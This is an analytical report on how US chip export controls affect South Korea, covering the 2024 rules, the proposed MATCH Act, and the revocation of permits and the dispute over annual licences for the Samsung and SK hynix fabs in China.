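The Footnote 5 rule is less severe for South Korea than its absence from the list of 33 suggests. South Korea belongs to Country Group A:5, a BIS category of close partners. For exports from these countries, the rule requires a licence only for one class of machines, 3B993, and only if the exporting country has no equivalent control. This class includes some deposition machines that BIS moved out of a stricter category. A Korean company shipping from Malaysia, which is outside the group, would need a licence for everything the rule covers, while a Japanese company shipping from there would need one only for 3B993.

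For exporters that are not Chinese-owned, the results are as follows:

| Item and buyer | Shipped from Japan | Shipped from South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Through-silicon-via etching machine to any fab in China | No US licence | US licence, unless Korea has an equivalent control |
| 3B993 deposition machine to a Footnote 5 company in China | No US licence | US licence, unless Korea has an equivalent control |
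| Stand-alone HBM to a Chinese company | US licence, unless the HBM exception applies | US licence, unless the HBM exception applies |

### Why 33 countries were exempt and South Korea was not

The 33 exempt countries are Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and 29 European states. The Bureau of Industry and Security said their governments belonged to multilateral export control regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and had the authority to control the most important equipment.

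Both statements are also true of South Korea. A more likely explanation is that Japan and the Netherlands had adopted equipment controls in 2023 and South Korea had not. That explanation is still incomplete, since the list includes countries such as Latvia and Luxembourg that have little chipmaking equipment to control. The July draft that Reuters described would have spared South Korea, so whether it would be exempt seems to have been open to negotiation until late in the process.

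The exemption also held the two allies to different standards. BIS exempted Japan by name, although Japan had never adopted a presumption of denial. South Korea could avoid the equipment rule only by matching US licensing policy as well as the list of machines, a test that Japan might have failed. This was a poor reward for years of talks from Seoul's point of view, but from Washington's it gave South Korea a reason to adopt controls that it had so far only said it was reviewing.

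Exempt countries had similar export limits, so South Korea arguably lost little by being left off the exemption list. Japanese toolmakers needed Tokyo's permission to export many of the same machines, although Tokyo's licensing policy was looser than Washington's. The exemption made no difference to HBM, which was a more valuable Korean product than chipmaking tools.

South Korea's trade ministry expected limited harm to Korean companies. That was plausible for equipment, because few Korean companies make the machines on the list. For HBM, the harm depended on whether other customers would buy the chips China no longer could, and the AI boom made that likely.

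The companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Most were in China, but a few were in Japan and South Korea, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list companies in any country. BIS said they were involved in developing and producing advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, or had supported China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. Nine of the 140 were designated Footnote 5, as were some companies already on the list. The Entity List restrictions on those companies now covered many foreign-made machines as well as American ones, though the country exemptions still applied.

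### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would make allies' exemption from US equipment controls conditional by law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, has no list of exempt countries, so Japan would have to qualify for the exemption BIS gave it in 2024.

As introduced, the bill gives the Commerce and State Departments 60 days after enactment to list the equipment and Chinese facilities it covers. Meanwhile, they must press allied governments to stop sales of the listed machines to China and to stop supplying or servicing the listed facilities. By day 150, they must either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has done so or name those that have not. US controls then extend to exports from the named countries. The departments can postpone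 the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply. The law would expire after five years.

If the president signed this version at the end of December 2026, allies would have until about the end of May 2027 to comply, or until late August with the waiver. BIS could lift the controls on a country that later complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its own controls.

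The bill covers more equipment than the 2024 rules. It includes at least every deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machine and all deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, whatever their performance. It also lets any amount of controlled US content establish jurisdiction. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that virtually every advanced chipmaking tool relies on something American.

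This would affect both sales and servicing at Tokyo Electron, which still sells heavily to China. Japanese officials would have to refuse the restricted sales if Japan matched the US controls, and American officials would refuse them if it did not. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that Tokyo Electron and ASML can still service machines in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, while their American competitors cannot. The April text would end this through a policy of denial. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators have since softened the provision, so that companies would need US permission to service restricted tools instead of facing an outright ban.

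The April text defines an "allied supplier country" as any country that makes covered equipment and is not a country of concern. It names neither South Korea nor Japan, but the definition probably includes South Korea because of its toolmakers. South Korea would then face the same deadline as Japan.

The bill is more generous to Korean chipmakers. It exempts fabs in China that exist when it becomes law, as long as companies from outside China and the other countries of concern continue to own and operate them. Samsung's plant in Xi'an and the SK hynix plants in Wuxi and Dalian appear to qualify. A new Korean fab in China would not, and an existing one could lose its exemption through a sale or joint venture with certain Chinese firms. The exemption would not restore the standing authorisations that BIS revoked for the Samsung and SK hynix plants in 2025.

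Under one part of the text, if South Korea failed to match the controls, the United States would have to block South Korean exports to covered Chinese facilities of any item that can be brought under US jurisdiction. These facilities include ones owned by Huawei, so on a literal reading the ban could apply to sales of Korean memory chips as well as machines.

### The case for the bill and the objections

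Senator Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in the Senate with colleagues including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. His office says that US controls are stricter than those of allies and that allied companies are therefore profiting by selling tools in place of American ones (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* argues that uniform controls would serve the allies' collective security. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) also supports the bill as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls.

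Servicing supports their case better than backfilling does, because there is a clear difference in who can maintain machines at advanced Chinese fabs. The commercial motive is just as clear. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Congressman Baumgartner's office, Representative Rich McCormick says aligned controls would help keep chip manufacturing and its jobs in the United States and among trusted partners.

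葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that the Dutch government has called the bill an unacceptable extension of US jurisdiction. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should settle export controls through consultation rather than have one ally impose them on the rest. The Netherlands has the most at stake because of ASML, which makes about 20% of its sales in China. JPMorgan estimated the proposed controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. 葉 also lists Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon among the companies under pressure, but reports no response from the Japanese or Korean government.

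CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the premise that Washington can align allied controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". The deadline carries a risk for the United States, because Japan and the Netherlands would find it harder to tell Beijing that they had acted independently if they changed their controls under an open American threat. But years of quieter diplomacy left the servicing gap open, and the sponsors can reasonably ask what another round without a deadline would achieve.

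In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Beijing objected, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but the House and Senate still had to agree on a final text.

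On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico, which called this a "significant endorsement" of measures that committee lawmakers wanted in the defence package. Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. Citing Bloomberg, he wrote on 4 December that the final text could appear within days. According to 葉, congressional leaders hoped to hold the final votes before the holiday recess. The MATCH Act had not become law as of 5 December.

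## Permits for Korean-owned factories in China

The December 2024 rules restrict what Korean companies can sell to Chinese buyers. Separate permits cover what American suppliers can send to the plants that Samsung and SK hynix run in China, at Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. These plants make roughly a third or more of their owners' NAND flash or DRAM. Since 2022, BIS has moved them from temporary waivers to a standing authorisation and then to one-year licences.

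### Temporary waivers, October 2022

The October 2022 rules covered the Korean plants but treated them more leniently than Chinese-owned fabs. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials would review licence applications for multinational-owned fabs case by case instead of presuming denial. Samsung's suppliers would therefore have had to apply for licences and wait, but their applications might have been approved.

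The restriction on American support for advanced fabs would have hurt the factories sooner. It took effect on 12 October 2022, and toolmakers keep engineers at large customers' plants to maintain the machines. Kim and Jeong report in *Hynix's Dalian in China and TSMC's Nanjing Factory Also* that KLA, Lam Research and ASML had begun pulling staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main NAND maker. An unnamed source in their article said the foreign-owned plants would have lost support for many machines in the same way.

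BIS granted waivers within days. SK hynix announced on 12 October that it and its suppliers could continue "activities necessary to maintain current production of integrated circuits in China" for a year, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix exempted from US export controls for 1 year* (2022). Baek's *US suspends export control of Samsung, SK in China for 1 year* (2022) reports that Samsung also received a one-year waiver. Intel, which still operated the Dalian plant it was selling to SK hynix in stages, received one too. The Korean government and the companies had reportedly warned US officials that the rules could cause a global chip shortage. Kim and Jeong cite a source who described the waivers as a stopgap while Washington worked out a longer-term plan.

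### Validated end-user status, 2023

The longer-term plan was to widen a permit the plants already had. Under the validated end-user (VEU) programme, which dates from 2007, US officials vet a factory once, and its suppliers can then ship listed items without a licence for each shipment. The Wuxi plant was first listed in 2010 and the Xi'an plant in 2013, long before the chip controls, but those early entries covered fewer items.

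The new entries, published in the Federal Register (2023) on 17 October, let Xi'an receive every item under US jurisdiction that it needed to develop or produce NAND, and let Wuxi do the same for DRAM. They excluded only equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its parts, software and technology. BIS also exempted the two plants from the October 2022 restrictions on supplying and supporting advanced fabs, which would otherwise have overridden VEU status. The entries had no expiry date and no limit on the number of machines. Under the same authorisation, Lam Research could ship Xi'an a spare part for an old production line or etching tools for a new one.

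In return, the companies accepted supervision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) sets out the conditions: civilian use only, US approval of the plant's customers, measures to protect the technology, technology roadmaps, and regular reporting and review. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments decides which companies to add to or remove from the list.

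Dalian's published authorisation was narrower than those of Xi'an and Wuxi. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of February 2025, which still names the plant as Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), authorises only certain categories of equipment, materials and technology. It doesn't include the exemption from the advanced-fab restrictions that Xi'an and Wuxi had. Dalian makes NAND above the 128-layer threshold for advanced memory, so this entry alone could not have covered all its needs. The plant presumably had some further permission that BIS did not publish. TSMC's plant in Nanjing had a VEU authorisation that was never made public, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

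The South Korean government welcomed the 2023 decision. Choi Sang-mok, the president's senior secretary for economic affairs, said that the chip companies' most significant trade issues "have been resolved", Fortune (2023) reported. According to KED Global, he also said the decision had greatly eased uncertainty over their investments in China, which suggests he expected the arrangement to last. Estevez called the authorisations "consistent with our close partnership" with South Korea.

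### The revocation of August 2025

On 29 August 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was ending the arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) from the list. SK hynix had completed its purchase of the Dalian plant earlier that year, so all three belonged to Korean companies. The removal took effect on 31 December, 120 days after the rule was published on 2 September, which gave the companies time to apply for licences.

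BIS estimated that suppliers would submit an extra 1,000 licence applications a year, each taking 29.7 minutes to complete, for a total of 495 hours of paperwork. This estimate excludes the wait for a decision, which was the companies' main concern. ArentFox Schiff noted that BIS already had licensing delays and might not issue approvals quickly enough to prevent disruption.

In its press release *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it intended to approve licences that let the companies operate their existing fabs, but not licences "to expand capacity or upgrade technology". This limit was a larger change than the paperwork, because memory makers cut their costs by moving to denser chips every few years. A plant that can't do so gradually becomes uncompetitive, even if every spare part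 arrives on time.

Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, justified the decision as part of a commitment to close loopholes, "particularly those that put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage". BIS added that no US-owned fab in China had the same privilege. That was true by August 2025, although Intel had owned a fab on the list, in Dalian, before selling it. Micron, the American company that competes most directly with Samsung and SK hynix, wasn't on the February 2025 list.

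But the revocation stood to hurt other American companies, including Applied Materials and Lam Research, by making it harder for them to sell machines to these plants. "Loophole" is also an odd word for a permit that four departments had reviewed and that required customer approvals and reporting. A better argument for Kessler's side is that the 2023 entries set no ceiling on how much advanced equipment could enter China, so the limits depended on reviews that outsiders couldn't see. He did not make that argument in the press release, which does not mention national security.

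Samsung and SK hynix declined to comment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix*. *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* (Jie, 2025) quotes a person in the Korean industry as saying that "chipmaking equipment is not plug-and-play." The person said that a new machine takes months to stabilise and that every shipment now faced an uncertain approval process. The same person expected the companies to keep upgrading within the regulatory limits, but with lower efficiency and profit.

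China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said the decision was "driven by selfishness" and would seriously destabilize the global chip supply chain. It urged Washington to reverse the decision and promised unspecified "necessary measures" to protect its enterprises. China had an interest in keeping the plants modern because they supply Chinese buyers with memory.

### Annual licences and the dispute over upgrades

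On 30 December 2025, a day before VEU status ended, two unnamed people said that the US government had granted Samsung and SK hynix annual licences for chipmaking equipment for 2026, according to Reuters' *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025). The licences cover certain equipment and technology in limited quantities. With them, the companies did not have to rely on BIS to process 1,000 separate applications.

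| Terms | Period | What suppliers could ship to the plants |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rules with no waiver | Never applied in full | Restricted items only with a licence, decided case by case |
| Temporary waiver | One year from October 2022 | Items for current production, with no further licences |
| Wider VEU status (Xi'an and Wuxi) | October 2023 to December 2025 | Anything needed for NAND or DRAM, except extreme ultraviolet equipment |
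| Annual licence | 2026 | Certain equipment and technology, up to set quantities |

With an annual licence, the plants don't have to wait for approval of every shipment. But the companies plan production lines several years ahead, and they have to reach a new agreement with BIS each year. In early November 2026, SK hynix was still negotiating its permits for 2027, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026).

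It is unclear how strictly BIS has applied its ban on upgrades. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, summarises a Reuters report from October 2026 based on four unnamed sources. They said that Samsung was converting its Xi'an factory from NAND of about 200 layers to 286 layers, and aimed to process 5,000 wafers of the new NAND a month by December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027. SK hynix was moving its Dalian factory from 192 layers to 240 or more, and reportedly had US approval for up to 240. It might also ask for permission to research NAND of more than 300 layers there.

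Both companies confirmed that they were upgrading their processes and said they were consulting closely with the US government. Samsung said it was complying with US export rules and was neither expanding capacity nor building a new plant. But the policy BIS announced in August 2025 covers technology upgrades as well as capacity expansion, and going from 200 layers to 286 looks like a technology upgrade on any ordinary reading.

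The two could both be true if BIS licensed more than its press release suggested, or if Samsung is using machines that it installed before the revocation or bought from suppliers outside US jurisdiction. Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment the United States had approved. The press release doesn't define "upgrade" or "expand", so the practical limits depend on the terms of the licences, which BIS doesn't publish.

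The companies have a commercial reason to push those limits. YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Kwon. Over the same period, Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK hynix's from 20% to 17%. YMTC already makes small quantities of 294-layer NAND. If BIS kept American machines out of the Korean plants and froze them at their present level, YMTC would probably win some of their customers, and the controls would have helped a firm they were supposed to hold back. The figures don't show that this has happened, because YMTC gained share while the Korean upgrades were under way.

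### The empty cleanroom in Dalian

BIS was stricter about SK hynix's request to add machines in Dalian. The company wanted licences to fill an empty cleanroom in its second building there with American equipment. Dalian is the only NAND plant of Solidigm, the California-based subsidiary that SK hynix formed from Intel's storage business. Solidigm was also planning to build two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, which might eventually have grown to $100 billion. It made the New York project conditional on the Dalian licences, arguing that higher output in China would help pay for construction in the United States.

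*SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes the talks, citing unnamed people. In late August 2026, Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler, who seemed excited about the investment and eager to find a solution. Nearly ten meetings followed, and the company redrafted its applications several times with the department's help. But at a meeting in late October, Kessler repeated that the United States did not want to send more American tools to China for upgrades or added capacity. His department had not formally refused the licence. The Treasury would also have had to waive its restrictions on outbound investment, and it was waiting to see what Commerce did.

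SK hynix argued that it would only be installing equipment in an existing cleanroom, not building a new factory. The building would not be new, but a fab's capacity depends on its machines. The company's own case for the New York project also depended on Dalian producing more, and BIS would find it hard to accept that case and still call the Dalian project "existing operations". SK hynix's better argument was that an exception would be worth making because the United States would gain two fabs in exchange for allowing more production of a type of memory that YMTC already makes in China.

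New York officials learned on 3 December 2026 that Solidigm was withdrawing, and Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported the decision the next day. Commerce still had not granted the additional licences, according to a person familiar with the matter. A spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, said it was unfortunate that the Trump administration "could not clear a path to support this investment". Solidigm did not publicly blame the licensing delay. It said it was exploring sites around the world and had made no decision.

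One of the people who told Reuters about the withdrawal said a slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed. TrendForce found that NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, ending a rally that had begun in late 2025. It forecast that supply would exceed demand in 2027 after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. In October, SK hynix had already suspended its plan to list Solidigm on a US stock exchange, which could have helped finance the plants. The company cited market conditions, and the suspension came after South Korean authorities raised concerns about shareholders' interests.

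These causes are difficult to separate. The missing licences were enough to stop the project on Solidigm's terms. But lower prices would have reduced the profit from any extra output in Dalian, so the company might have postponed construction even if Kessler had agreed. Anthony Picente, the executive of the county where the plants would have stood, said that Solidigm still needed licences and that a federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year. He said the company "just couldn't get everything they needed in place" to commit to Marcy or any other site, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026).

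### Was the revocation meant to put pressure on Seoul?

US officials had been asking South Korea to adopt matching controls since at least early 2024, and they could threaten to revoke the permits if it refused. But the press release and the Federal Register rule on the revocation don't show that they carried out such a threat, and neither contains a request to the South Korean government. In the press release, Kessler wrote about competition and loopholes. The rule states only that the review committee had decided to remove the three entities.

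The design of the August 2025 measure also counts against reading it as pressure on Seoul to adopt export controls. South Korea can avoid some of the December 2024 licence requirements by adopting equivalent controls, and the MATCH Act would give it a deadline for doing so. BIS offered no such exchange in August 2025, so Samsung would have lost its VEU status even if Seoul had adopted every control that Estevez requested. TSMC's Nanjing plant lost its authorisation on the same date, which suggests that the policy applied to foreign-owned fabs in China generally.

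The Biden administration came closer to linking the permits to cooperation on export controls. When BIS widened VEU status in 2023, it said the decision reflected consultations with Seoul through several channels, including a joint working group on export controls. South Korean officials could reasonably have concluded that cooperating would help their companies keep the permits. This is an inference, as BIS did not present the permits as a reward for any particular Korean measure.

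Under Trump, the permits became linked to investment in the United States. Reuters reported that SK hynix was under growing pressure from the administration to expand manufacturing there. Licences that expire every year give officials a regular opportunity to ask for more. Yet according to the available accounts, the company itself proposed building a New York factory in exchange for the Dalian licences, and Commerce did not accept. If officials had mainly wanted to use the permits to win investment, they would have had good reason to accept a $45 billion project. Kessler's position makes more sense if he wanted to limit the growth of advanced chipmaking in China for its own sake. Lutnick's reported enthusiasm suggests that others in the administration might have accepted the offer.

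Washington's handling of the permits may make Seoul less willing to join the export controls. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. He quotes a commentary in China's Global Times accusing the United States of "putting its geopolitical objectives ahead of South Korean companies' commercial interests" and urging the chipmakers to resist. Lee acknowledges that Beijing wants to draw Seoul away from Washington. But Korean officials asked to give up more sales to China can now point out that the settlement Choi welcomed in 2023 lasted only a little over two years.
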